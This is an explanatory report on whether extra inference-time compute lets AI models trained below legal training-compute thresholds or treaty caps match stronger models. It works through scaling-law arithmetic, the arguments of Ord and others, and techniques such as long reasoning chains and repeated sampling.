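# Inference-time compute as a loophole in limits on training compute

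## What do limits on AI compute count, and why do they count training?

Compute is the amount of calculation a computer performs. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) use compute to train a model, and they and their customers use more each time they run it. Lawmakers in the European Union and California use the amount of training compute to decide which models carry extra legal duties, and several proposed treaties would ban building some models on the same basis. But using more compute to run a model can often improve its results, so a model trained below a legal limit might perform like one trained above it. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) lists this among four techniques that could let a developer stay under a training limit without giving up capability. The size of the loophole depends on the amounts of compute involved, and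 so on how people count them.

### Parameters, tokens and operations

Limits on training compute count the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used in training. One FLOP is a single calculation, such as adding or multiplying two decimal numbers. FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures a chip's speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100, a chip built for AI work, which can perform 312 trillion FLOP/s, or about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. Training totals are so large that people in the field compare them in orders of magnitude. One order of magnitude is a factor of ten, and two are a factor of 100.

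A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, used to predict what comes next in a passage of text. It takes in and produces text as tokens, each a short word or part of one. During training, a program gives the model a passage, compares its prediction for each next token with the real one, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. The first and long stage, pre-training, uses trillions of tokens of general text. Post-training then refines the model, for instance by fine-tuning it on selected examples or by rewarding good answers (reinforcement learning). Pistillo and Villalobos point out that pre-training and fine-tuning use the same basic operations but differ in the amount of training, the kind of data and the effect. Training compute is all the computation used to set the parameters in both stages.

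Inference means running a trained model with its parameters fixed. Inference compute is the computation this takes for a single task, such as answering one question or writing one program, unless the term refers to the total across all users.

Two short formulas cover most of what follows. They come from Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. To process one token, the computer multiplies each parameter by an incoming number and adds the result to a running sum, which makes two operations per parameter. A model with N parameters therefore needs about 2N FLOP per token. Training needs that same forward pass and then a backward pass, which works out how each parameter contributed to the error and costs roughly twice as much. Together they come to 6N FLOP for each token of training data. With D training tokens:

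- Training compute ≈ 6 × N × D
- Inference compute ≈ 2 × N × tokens processed

DeepMind trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Training took about 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (1.4 × 10^12), or 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP, which would keep a single A100 chip running at full speed for about sixty years. Running the model takes 2 × 70 × 10^9, or 1.4 × 10^11 FLOP per token, so an answer of 1,000 tokens requires 1.4 × 10^14 FLOP, which the same chip could in principle perform in half a second. Training therefore took about four billion times as much compute as the answer. A user could use a million times the normal compute on one question and still use less than a thousandth of the training compute.

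Summed over all users, inference can use more compute than training. Dividing training compute, 6ND, by inference compute per token, 2N, gives 3D, so the two totals are equal once a model has processed three times as many tokens as it was trained on. For Chinchilla that is 4.2 trillion tokens. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing trends in AI, notes that inference compute over a model's lifetime often greatly exceeds training compute. Arguments about the loophole go wrong when people confuse the compute for a single use, which is tiny compared with training, with the total for all uses, which is often larger.

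The formulas are approximations. Kaplan and colleagues left out a term that grows with the length of the text in the model's context, because it was small for the models they studied. But for a model of Chinchilla's shape, this term reaches 2N in their fuller formula when that text is about 98,000 tokens long, so the 2N figure is too low for very long tasks.

### Scaling laws and the square-root rule

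Kaplan and colleagues trained many language models of different sizes and measured each one's loss, a score for how badly a model predicts the next token. Loss fell smoothly as parameters, data and compute grew, and some trends held across more than seven orders of magnitude. These trends, called scaling laws, are power laws, so multiplying an input by a given factor reduces the loss by the same proportion each time. Doubling the number of parameters cut the loss by only about 5%, and the fitted exponent for compute implies that ten times the compute, used efficiently, cuts it by only about 11%.

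For a fixed amount of training compute, a larger model must be trained on fewer tokens. The compute-optimal mix of model size and data is the one with the lowest loss. Kaplan and colleagues thought most of any extra compute should go into model size. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, disagreed after training more than 400 models. In one of their three methods, they trained models of different sizes at each of nine fixed amounts of compute. At each amount, loss fell and then rose as model size increased, and the lowest point marked the best size. All three methods implied that parameters and data should grow in about equal proportion. Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the earlier result partly to a training schedule that Kaplan and colleagues had not adjusted to the amount of data, which made shorter runs look worse than they needed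 to be.

DeepMind tested this by training Chinchilla with the same compute budget as Gopher, its older model with 280 billion parameters, but with a quarter of the parameters and over four times the data. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, while Gopher scored 60.0%. Chinchilla's ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter became the standard rule of thumb.

A second rule follows from it. Substituting D = 20N into the training formula gives training compute C = 6 × N × 20N = 120N². The number of parameters N is then √(C/120), and compute per token, 2N, is √(C/30), so compute per token grows as the square root of training compute. If a developer uses 100 times as much compute for training, each token takes ten times as much to produce. Hoffmann and colleagues' projections fit this rule. They put the optimal training compute at 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP for a model of 280 billion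 parameters and 1.27 × 10^26 FLOP for one of a trillion. The larger model has 3.6 times the parameters, which is the square root of the 12.8-fold increase in compute. Epoch AI found roughly the same relation between training compute and compute for a single inference in language models published since 2012, though with a lot of scatter.

This matters for the loophole because smaller models take less compute to run. A compute-optimal model trained with a hundredth of a larger one's compute uses a tenth as much compute per token, which offsets part of the extra inference.

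Any fixed ratio of data to parameters would give a square root, since changing the ratio changes only the constant. But developers don't keep to a fixed ratio. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) lists several models that fall far from 20 tokens per parameter, and *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) adds Meta's larger Llama 3 model. The last three columns below give the formulas' results for those model sizes.

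| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Training FLOP (6ND) | FLOP per token (2N) | FLOP per token by the square-root rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 3.2 × 10^23 | 3.5 × 10^11 | 1.0 × 10^11 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 | 5.0 × 10^23 | 5.6 × 10^11 | 1.3 × 10^11 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 5.9 × 10^23 | 1.4 × 10^11 | 1.4 × 10^11 |
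| Llama 3 8B | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 1,875 | 7.2 × 10^23 | 1.6 × 10^10 | 1.5 × 10^11 |
| Llama 3 70B | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 214 | 6.3 × 10^24 | 1.4 × 10^11 | 4.6 × 10^11 |

Llama 3 8B took more compute to train than Chinchilla but needs about a ninth as much to run. Meta did this on purpose. Twenty tokens per parameter is the best ratio when only training compute matters, but a company that expects to serve many users will willingly use extra training compute to get a small model that is cheap to run. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication study, mentions evidence that better data lowers the best ratio. Many recent models also use a mixture-of-experts design, which sends each token through only a few of the model's sub-networks. For those models, N in both formulas has to mean the parameters active for a given token, which can be a small fraction of the total. The square-root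 rule is therefore accurate to about an order of magnitude for real models, and more accurate than that only for compute-optimal ones.

### The case for counting training

Heim and Koessler, writing at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, explain why a regulator would choose training compute over other measures. They start from the scaling laws and argue that more training compute tends to mean lower loss, lower loss tends to mean more capability, and more capable models can do more harm if somebody misuses them or if the models pursue the wrong aims. They call this correlation the most important of training compute's useful features and perhaps the most controversial. It has generally held so far. Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, updated in November 2026, still reports that more compute, power and data have consistently led to better performance.

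Training compute is a practical measure because a developer who has chosen N and D can calculate 6ND before the training run starts, and developers plan such runs carefully because they tie up tens of thousands of chips. A regulator can therefore ask for precautions during training, such as protection against theft of the model. Test scores, user counts and inference compute don't exist at that point. Inference compute depends on what people later ask of the model and how long they let it work, and it can differ a millionfold between two uses of the same model on the same day.

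Outsiders can also check the figure. A cloud company can estimate the total from how many chips a customer rented and for how long, without access to the customer's code or data. Because more compute costs more money, small firms fall outside the limits. Heim and Koessler estimate the computing cost of a 10^25 FLOP run at about $7 million and of a 10^26 FLOP run at about $70 million, using a chip rental price they describe as optimistic.

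Scarce hardware is often part of the argument, though it is not among the six features Heim and Koessler list. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) says compute is used as a proxy because it is quantifiable, detectable and excludable, and because chip manufacturing is concentrated among a few producers. Authorities can find a large stock of specialised chips and stop someone from buying them, which they can't do with an idea or a dataset. This matters more in a treaty, where the parties distrust each other, than in a reporting law.

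Resistance to evasion is the feature most vulnerable to the loophole. Heim and Koessler argue that a developer cannot use less training compute and keep the same capabilities, at least for a given architecture and training algorithm. This is true of the model when training ends, but it leaves open whether someone can recover the lost capability afterwards by running the model for longer.

Experts and lawmakers also disagree about what belongs in the training total. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training. They argue that the scaling laws describe pre-training, and that fine-tuning usually adds only around 1% to the compute (14% in the largest case they knew of, apart from one small robotics model). Developers also fine-tune the same model repeatedly, so the total would have to be recalculated each time. Lawmakers, by contrast, do count post-training. But Heim and Koessler also cite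 estimates that post-training techniques can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would, so the compute figure can miss much of what makes a model capable even before inference is considered.

Heim and Koessler conclude that training compute is "only a very crude proxy for risk", because compute correlates only loosely with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk. They recommend using it as an initial filter to pick out the few models worth a closer look. Those models are then tested to find out what they can do, and the developer must adopt safeguards based on the results. Heim and Koessler compare this to American ecological risk assessment, where a contaminant above a set concentration triggers a fuller study. California's legislators acknowledged the same limit in the findings of their statute, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53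 September 2025* (2025), where they wrote that models behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk too. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, reports a harsher view from the researcher Sara Hooker, who holds that the relationship between training compute and risk is neither stable nor monotonic, which would make even the filter unreliable. Ansari keeps the filter but does not think it is enough on its own.

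### Thresholds and caps

Heim and Koessler's defence concerns only a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which legal duties such as reporting or testing apply. A compute cap, by contrast, prohibits the activity altogether above a set amount.

- **Thresholds:** 10^25 FLOP in the EU, according to the European Commission's *Article 51*, and 10^26 in California, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025).
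- **Caps:** between 10^24 and 10^27 FLOP in treaty proposals.

At the Chinchilla ratio, 10^25 FLOP is enough to train a model of about 290 billion parameters on 5.8 trillion tokens, and 10^26 FLOP is enough to train one of about 910 billion parameters on 18 trillion tokens. The highest treaty figure allows 1,000 times as much training compute as the lowest, which corresponds to about 32 times as much compute per token under the square-root rule.

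If a model falls below a threshold, the authorities lose a notification and the testing that would have followed, while the developer saves only the cost of compliance. The authorities still have other ways to identify the model. The European Commission, for example, can classify a model as a systemic risk based on its capabilities even if it falls below 10^25 FLOP. Lawmakers can also change the threshold, although they may be slow to do so. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged an update to the European figure, but that the Commission had not committed to one.

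A cap on training has no such second stage unless its drafters add one, so the compute figure alone determines whether a model is allowed. If inference can lift a permitted model to the level that the cap exists to prevent, the treaty fails even when every party complies. Developers also have a stronger incentive to get more out of their existing models under a cap, because they may not train larger ones. Heim and Koessler advise regulators to pair crude measures with inexpensive, provisional requirements and to keep costly, final ones for better measures. A training cap instead bases an outright ban on a crude measure. Substituting inference compute for training compute might therefore defeat a cap even at a level that would leave a threshold workable.

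## How does the loophole argument run, and what must be true for it to succeed?

Someone who may not train a larger model, or would rather not report one, can use more compute to run a smaller one instead. For this to defeat a limit on training compute, four premises have to hold:

1. The limit counts training compute and leaves inference free. The wording of each law or treaty settles this.
2. Capability rises with inference compute as well as with training compute. Tests of a single model at several inference budgets bear on this.
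3. The rise is large enough to carry a model across the line. This depends on the exchange rate, meaning how many orders of magnitude of extra inference compute it takes to save one order of magnitude of training compute at equal performance. It also depends on the plateau, the point beyond which more inference compute no longer improves a model's results.
4. Somebody can afford that much inference on the tasks that matter. The relevant evidence is the price of compute and the range of tasks that respond to it.

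If all four hold, a person can obey the limit and still get the capability that it exists to catch or prevent.

The first premise holds for the main threshold regimes. Ansari compared the EU's AI Act, Britain's non-statutory frontier code and the now-revoked US Executive Order 14110, which required reports on models above 10^26 FLOP. None attached a duty to inference. The second premise has become better supported over time. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) report in *Position*, a paper from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), that extra inference did little to improve older models. Reinforcement learning then produced reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before they answer and gain much more from extra inference. How much a model gains therefore depends partly on how its developer trained it.

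Most of the dispute is about the third and fourth premises, which have to be true of the same tasks. Extra inference compute might greatly improve a model's results in competition mathematics, where a program can check each answer, but that wouldn't help anyone get around a limit aimed at biological weapons unless the model also got better at the work of making them. A poor exchange rate only means that the loophole takes more inference compute, whereas if the gains plateau below the line, no amount will be enough.

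### From a warning in 2023 to Ord's example

Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson set out much of this before the first reasoning models, in Epoch AI's *Trading off compute in training and inference* (2023). They examined five techniques for trading one kind of compute for the other and concluded that, in some cases, extra inference might match the effect of 100 times more training compute, about the difference between GPT-3 and GPT-4. They expected a company with millions of users to sell a version that uses little inference compute, because it wants cheap answers, but the same company could run a much stronger version for its own staff or a few customers. They advised anyone drafting policy on dangerous capabilities to take this into account.

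Sara Hooker's 2024 critique of compute thresholds was broader than the loophole argument. Pistillo and Villalobos quote Hooker as objecting that thresholds ignore many large improvements because "they don't contribute to training FLOP". These improvements include inference, better data and access to outside tools. Since Hooker objects to training compute as a proxy for risk in general, the critique doesn't depend on a particular exchange rate between training and inference compute. If it is right, counting inference would fix only one of several problems. Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker raised relevant challenges but misjudged what thresholds can and should do, and did not accurately describe the rules that use them.

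In February 2025, Pistillo and Villalobos examined inference as a legal loophole and found it in Executive Order 14110, the AI Act and SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024.

In the same month, *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), by the Oxford University researcher Toby Ord, gave a numerical example of the danger. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP would fall below both the European and the American thresholds. Run with 10,000 times as much inference compute, it might perform like a model trained with 10^27 FLOP, which is above both. Ord wrote that this "threatens to break this entire approach".

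The example roughly follows a rule of thumb in the same paper:

- Effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

Under this rule, increasing inference compute by a factor of 10,000, or four orders of magnitude, is equivalent to increasing training compute by 2.8 orders of magnitude. That raises the model's effective training compute from 10^24 to about 6 × 10^26, which Ord's example rounds up to 10^27. The 0.7 is a middle value. Ord reports a range of 0.5 to 1, which would put the result anywhere between 10^26 and 10^28.

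As with Chinchilla, a single use takes far less compute than the training run, even at this scale. By the square-root rule, a compute-optimal model trained with 10^24 FLOP needs about 1.8 × 10^11 FLOP per token. An answer of 1,000 tokens with 10,000 times the usual compute would take 1.8 × 10^18 FLOP, or about an hour and a half on one A100 chip at full speed. Training took more than 500,000 times as much. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Ord argued that enforcement could therefore miss a single large use. A company that gave every user a million times the usual inference would be easy to notice. If it did so once, for its own purposes, it would use only as much compute as a million ordinary users, and someone adding up the company's total compute might never detect it.

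Ord also argued that inference scaling poses a problem beyond measurement. A training threshold regulates an object, as a gun law might cover automatic weapons but not other guns. With inference scaling, the danger depends on how people use the object, and rules about use are harder to enforce. Ord told 80,000 Hours that he did not think thresholds on pre-training compute could overcome this problem, though he still saw a role for other controls, such as knowing who owns the chips.

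In the February paper, Ord acknowledged the plateau, writing that a model of GPT-4's level might be unable to make good use of 100,000 times its normal inference compute. But he thought AI companies were pushing the plateau back quickly, and pointed to a chart on which OpenAI's o3 used 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the third premise requires one fixed model to keep improving across the whole range, while o3 and o1-mini are separate models. Some of o3's advantage may come from its training.

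### How Ord softened the claim, and why

In October 2025 GovAI published Ord's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, a revised version of his February paper. In the February abstract, Ord had warned that rapid scaling of inference would "derail the current paradigm" of governing AI through training thresholds. In the October report, he wrote that it would "complicate" this strategy and "potentially undermine" some measures.

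The change comes from a new argument, not new measurements. The October report keeps the example of the 10^24 model, the worry about plateaus, and the same range for the exchange rate, now written as a 3- to 10-fold gain in training compute for each tenfold increase in inference. Ord adds that models trained with large amounts of compute also benefit from inference scaling, so the most capable models will probably still be those trained with a lot of compute. He concludes that regulators need not abandon thresholds, but should take inference into account when they assess a model. He notes that developers are already told to do so in the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which details what the AI Act requires of the most advanced models.

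Ord also changed his description of what thresholds are for, and this may matter more. In February, he described them as separating systems that could be dangerous from those that could not. In October, he described them as identifying a handful of systems with "especially significant or uncertain capabilities". A threshold fails at the first purpose as soon as one model below it becomes dangerous, but it can still serve the second as long as it picks out the models that most deserve a closer look.

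Both of Ord's papers also discuss using inference to train stronger models, a separate route that doesn't rely on heavy inference by the final user.

In *The Inference Gap* (2026), a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, Caparelli Piochi revives the bolder claim that training-centred governance is already "superseded", and identifies three gaps in such governance. The first, "threshold decoupling", is the same loophole, in which developers combine a training run below the threshold with heavy inference to reach frontier capability without the stricter scrutiny. "Evaluation staleness" arises when safety tests use a fixed inference budget and therefore miss what the model can do with a larger one. "Reasoning opacity" makes auditing harder because companies often hide a model's intermediate steps, and even visible steps may not reflect what produced the answer.

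Caparelli Piochi's main example of decoupling is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model that matched the reported performance of OpenAI's o1. It was trained with about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly a third of the European threshold. The example shows that a model below the threshold can reach frontier performance, but not that inference made the difference, because o1 also reasons at length before it answers. Better data or training methods could explain the match.

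The paper's treatment of AI agents, which carry out long tasks through many model calls, needs a similar correction. Caparelli Piochi observes that one task can involve hundreds of calls and that total inference compute can far exceed training compute. The second point is plausible only for a great many tasks added together. With Ord's model trained on 10^24 FLOP, a single task of 500 calls at 100,000 tokens each would take about 9 × 10^18 FLOP, roughly a hundred-thousandth of the training compute.

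### Evasion, a leaking cap and growth after approval

People who write about the loophole have at least three different failures in mind, and how much the argument relies on each premise depends on which failure they mean.

Pistillo and Villalobos are concerned with deliberate evasion. A developer could train a model above 10^25 FLOP but chooses a smaller one and makes up the difference with extra compute at inference. In the EU, this might let it avoid the duties to evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The plan makes sense only if the fourth premise holds commercially, because each request costs more to serve for as long as the product is on sale. Pistillo and Villalobos therefore suspect that the technique may be less of a concern than it first appears.

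That doubt is weaker now that companies routinely sell long reasoning to the public. But they sell it because customers want better answers. Developers above the threshold have the same reason to sell it, so little of this spending is meant to escape regulation.

Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, doubts that the European Commission's power to designate models by their capabilities offers much protection. The EU's AI Office has limited staff and cannot test every general-purpose model, so regulators have probably relied on knowing which few companies lead the field. The training-compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP is formally a presumption, but Caputo expects it to settle most cases in practice. If reasoning techniques let many smaller companies reach the frontier, the Commission could fail to identify which of their models to designate, even though it has the power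 to do so.

A cap can fail without any attempt at evasion. It is meant to guarantee that nobody reaches some level of capability, so one well-funded user and a few important tasks are enough to satisfy the fourth premise. Ord expected the threat to start this way, with somebody using perhaps 100,000 times the normal inference compute on a few problems. The cost of serving millions of customers discourages evasion but is irrelevant here. The user also doesn't have to be the developer. Goemans and colleagues point out that malicious actors could avoid having to defeat the safeguards on a company's own system by using models whose parameters are freely available.

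Ord wrote about thresholds, but the example exactly fits a cap proposed by the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. The team's proposed treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026), a study from MIRI's fellowship programme, tests Ord's argument against that figure. If Ord's numbers held, a model trained within the cap could perform like one trained with 1,000 times the compute the cap allows.

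A model can become more capable after approval even if nobody evades the rules or spends unusual amounts at the start. An authority tests the model and allows its release, and later somebody finds a better way to run it. Goemans and colleagues call such improvements "non-model gains", because the model itself stays the same. The gains can come from extra inference, better tools and surrounding software, or access to restricted assets such as classified data. In one of their examples, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a model with only four billion parameters, used a new inference technique to match larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. Developers try to anticipate such gains before release, but they can't predict everything that users will build.

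In this version the third premise is partly about techniques that do not exist yet, so a plateau measured today offers limited reassurance. Evaluators can reduce the problem by testing models with far more inference than ordinary users will pay for. Villalobos and Atkinson recommended such tests in 2023 to preview capabilities that would later become widely available. But evaluators can't test a method that nobody has invented. And if the developer has published the model's parameters, withdrawing approval will not retrieve the copies already made.

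Growth in inference compute after approval undermines thresholds as well as caps, because it weakens the tests that a threshold triggers. A model can cross the threshold and pass its evaluation at an inference budget that is soon small compared with later ones.

### The reply that larger models gain too

Defenders of thresholds can accept much of this and still keep the threshold where it is. If inference compute improves every model, those with more training compute should stay ahead, and the threshold will still identify the strongest ones. Ord added this comparison in October 2025. It fits the use of a threshold as an initial filter, which Heim and Koessler recommend and Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* also defends. Such a filter only has to select the right models for testing without burdening everyone else.

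Ord's rule of thumb shows the limits of the reply. If one model is trained with 10^24 FLOP and another with 10^26, and both get 10,000 times the usual inference compute, each gains the equivalent of 2.8 orders of magnitude of training compute. The smaller then performs like a model trained with 10^26.8 FLOP and the larger like one trained with 10^28.8. The gap between them is unchanged, so a threshold at 10^25 still separates the stronger model from the weaker. But if governments had capped training at 10^25 FLOP to stop anyone from reaching the ordinary capability of the 10^26 model, the cap would fail. It would block the larger model, but the smaller one would be legal and, with the extra inference compute, would exceed that level.

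The reply succeeds when a limit on training compute is meant to identify the frontier, but fails when the limit is meant to keep everyone below an absolute level of danger. This depends on the limit's purpose, not its legal name, so a reporting threshold meant to catch every model that could help make a biological weapon has the same weakness as a cap. A miss is less serious with a reporting threshold, however, because the authority can still find and test the model by other means.

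Even for finding the frontier, the reply assumes that people run large and small models with similar amounts of inference compute. In the example above, the smaller model performs better if only its owner uses the extra compute. A regulator looking for the strongest models can tolerate some of this, because the larger model's owner could also add compute and regain the lead.

The reply also assumes that training compute ranks models roughly correctly, which has become less reliable. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*, written with policy staff at Google DeepMind, pre-training made up 90–99% of training compute when the EU drafted its act, and more of it consistently meant stronger models. Developers now rely heavily on other methods, including distillation, which trains one model to reproduce the outputs of another. DeepSeek-R1's position may be due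 more to such changes than to inference. Either way, the European filter would not have caught it by compute alone.

Ruiloba Portilla's results support the reply but also show its limit. The study grouped published benchmark scores by the models' estimated training compute and the number of tokens they used. Groups with more training compute scored higher at any given token budget, as a threshold requires. But on GPQA-Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, models trained with about 10^24 FLOP matched the 70% score of models trained with about 10^25 by using roughly 14 times as many tokens. If 70% had marked the dangerous level, a cap at 10^24 would have failed even though the ranking by training compute still held.

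Ruiloba Portilla nevertheless concludes that training limits remain viable, and for a cap, the plateau in scores is the better evidence. In every release period studied, scores stopped rising past a certain number of tokens, which makes the full jump from 10^24 to 10^27 look less likely. However, the data cover only single runs of each benchmark and leave out repeated sampling, in which a user runs a model many times on one task and selects among the answers. Villalobos and Atkinson found their largest savings in training compute with that technique, on tasks where answers are easy to check. A cap depends on the plateau, and repeated sampling is the technique most likely to shift it.

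## How does extra computation at inference make a model more capable?

A language model with N parameters does roughly the same amount of arithmetic for every token, about 2N FLOP, whether the question is easy or hard. Except in a few experimental designs that pass each token through the same layers several times, putting more compute into a hard question means having the model process more tokens. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (Hariri, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sorts the techniques by how they use those tokens: to extend a single line of reasoning, to produce many finished answers to choose from, or to explore several unfinished answers and drop the weak ones. Teams of AI agents combine all three.

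### Longer chains of reasoning

A model that answers immediately has to choose the start of its answer in a single pass through its parameters. If it writes out intermediate steps first, each step becomes part of the input for the next, so the model can do a five-stage calculation one stage at a time. It can also check and correct a result before giving an answer.

Raschka (2025), in *The State of LLM Reasoning Model Inference*, gives the simple rule that a response twice as long takes twice the compute. Very long chains take somewhat more than that because processing a long context adds compute. For a model of Chinchilla's shape, a chain of 98,000 tokens takes about 1.5 times the compute that the 2N formula gives.

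Every model also has a maximum context length, which researchers at the UK AI Security Institute worked around with context compaction. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), the model wrote a summary once the running text passed 130,000 tokens, and the summary replaced the earlier part. The model could also submit an answer, go back to work and submit another, up to 999 times. These two methods let a single attempt at a task in the main experiment run to between 5 and 30 million tokens, one to three orders of magnitude more than evaluators usually allow.

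The earliest way to get longer reasoning was to add a phrase such as "think step by step" to the question. Raschka describes a later method, s1, whose developers inserted the word "Wait" into the model's text to make it continue and recheck its work. Hariri and colleagues point out that a model using a single chain of reasoning, however long, can recover from an early misunderstanding of the problem only by revising its own work, because it has no other attempt to fall back on. Raschka also mentions research that found the opposite problem in models like OpenAI's o1, which often switched away from a promising approach too soon.

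### Teaching a model to use the extra tokens

Extra tokens help only if the model does something useful with them. Pre-training teaches a model to predict ordinary text, which is poor preparation for working on one problem for 50,000 tokens. Reinforcement learning directly trains the model to do this kind of extended work. The model attempts many problems, mostly in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer. Training then adjusts the parameters to make the kinds of reasoning that led to right answers more likely, so people don't have to write out the reasoning for the model to copy.

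Reasoning models of this kind began with OpenAI's o1, announced in September 2024. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), o1 learned through reinforcement learning to recognise and correct its mistakes, break difficult steps into simpler ones, and try another approach when the current one isn't working. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American high-school students, o1 solved 74% of the problems with one attempt at each, while GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without this training, solved 12%.

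The announcement included two charts of o1's accuracy on AIME, one plotted against training compute and the other against inference compute. Both used a logarithmic scale for compute, and accuracy rose in roughly a straight line, so each further gain of the same size required multiplying the compute again. The newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge noted that the gain from inference looked similar to the gain from training, or even larger, and concluded that one could be traded for the other surprisingly well. But it took the training chart to show pre-training, while OpenAI described it as showing reinforcement learning. The charts are good evidence that o1 improved with more of either kind of compute, but they don't show how much pre-training a developer could have saved.

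The gap between GPT-4o and o1 is ambiguous in the same way, since o1 had both more training and more tokens per answer. Raschka notes that developers usually combine heavy training with extra inference, even though charts like OpenAI's make them look like alternatives. McFadyen and colleagues ran three successive models each from Anthropic and OpenAI with the same software, instructions and token budgets. The newer models usually scored higher at large budgets, where they solved harder tasks and solved them more reliably. So part of the benefit of inference compute depends on training the developer has to do first.

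The Decoder's *Compute scaling drives reasoning model gains but cannot last forever*, which covers a 2025 analysis by Epoch AI, reports that the reasoning stage of training typically took between 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP at the time. DeepSeek-R1 took about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, and OpenAI used ten times as much compute for o3 as for o1. Epoch AI expected that, if growth continued at the same pace, reasoning training could use as much compute by 2026 as a leading model's entire training.

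This matters for the loophole because lawmakers count post-training towards the total. A reasoning stage like DeepSeek-R1's would use only 6% of the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but 60% of the 10^24 FLOP cap that MIRI's team proposes, leaving much less for pre-training. But a developer can do it with far less compute. Microsoft used under 10^20 FLOP for this stage of Phi-4-reasoning, relying heavily on training examples that other AI systems had generated.

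### Repeated sampling with a verifier

Language models normally choose each token partly at random, so the same question can produce a different answer each time. Repeated sampling generates several answers and keeps one that passes a verifier, such as a test suite for a computer program or a proof checker for a mathematical proof. Generating k answers takes k times as much compute as generating one, although the model needs to process the question only once. Running the verifier takes additional compute.

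Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p. It fails with probability 1 − p, and if the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k. Therefore:

- Chance of at least one success in k tries = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a probability p = 1% of solving a problem on each try, it has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 100 tries and a 99.996% chance in 1,000. Each try is still 99% likely to fail, but the verifier picks out the rare success, so with 1,000 tries the user gets a right answer nearly every time. The number of tries needed is proportional to 1/p, so a problem with p = 0.01% takes 10,000 tries to reach 63%.

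On real sets of problems, the success rate rises much more slowly. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) tested an open model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, on SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real bugs and requests from software projects. The model solved 15.9% of them with one attempt each and 56% with 250 attempts. If p were 15.9% for every problem, the formula would predict 99% after 25 attempts.

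The formula fails here because problems differ in p. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves that using the average p in the formula gives an upper limit, which a set of problems reaches only if all of them are equally hard. Easy problems are soon solved, so further attempts at them achieve nothing, and further attempts at hard problems barely raise the chance of solving them. The table shows this for three invented sets of problems, each with an average 1% chance of success on a single try.

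| Tries per problem | Every problem at 1% | Half at 2%, half at zero | A tenth each at 9%, 0.9%, 0.09% and 0.009%, the rest at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 10% | 9% | 7% |
| 100 | 63% | 43% | 17% |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 50% | 27% |
| 10,000 | nearly 100% | 50% | 36% |

In the last column, every tenfold increase in tries adds between 6 and 10 percentage points. This is close to a straight line when the number of tries is plotted on a logarithmic scale, and Brown and colleagues often saw the same pattern in their data.

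Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, confirmed the explanation with results from the same experiments. On each mathematics problem, the chance of failure fell exponentially with the number of tries, as the formula predicts. The average over all the problems followed a much slower power law, because a small share of problems had an extremely low p and stayed unsolved after a great many tries. They also proved that if the density of problems at small values of p is proportional to p^(b − 1), the average failure rate shrinks in proportion to k^(−b) once k is large, and that the reverse holds under mild assumptions. An evaluator can therefore estimate the spread of p from a modest number of runs and forecast the result of a much larger number. In their tests on artificial data, this took two to four orders of magnitude less inference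 compute than fitting the curve directly.

Repeated sampling can make rare successes reliable only if training has made them possible, and for some problems p is effectively zero. Brown and colleagues ran Pythia, a family of eight small models, on competitive programming problems, and none solved a single problem, even with 10,000 tries at each. They suspected that Pythia's training data contained too little code. A model gives almost any text some tiny probability, so unlimited tries would eventually succeed. But a problem with p = 0.03% would have only a 5% chance of going unsolved after 10,000 tries, so the true values were probably lower. On a set of mathematics problems, by contrast, a Pythia model with 160 million parameters solved 0.27% with one try and 57% with 10,000.

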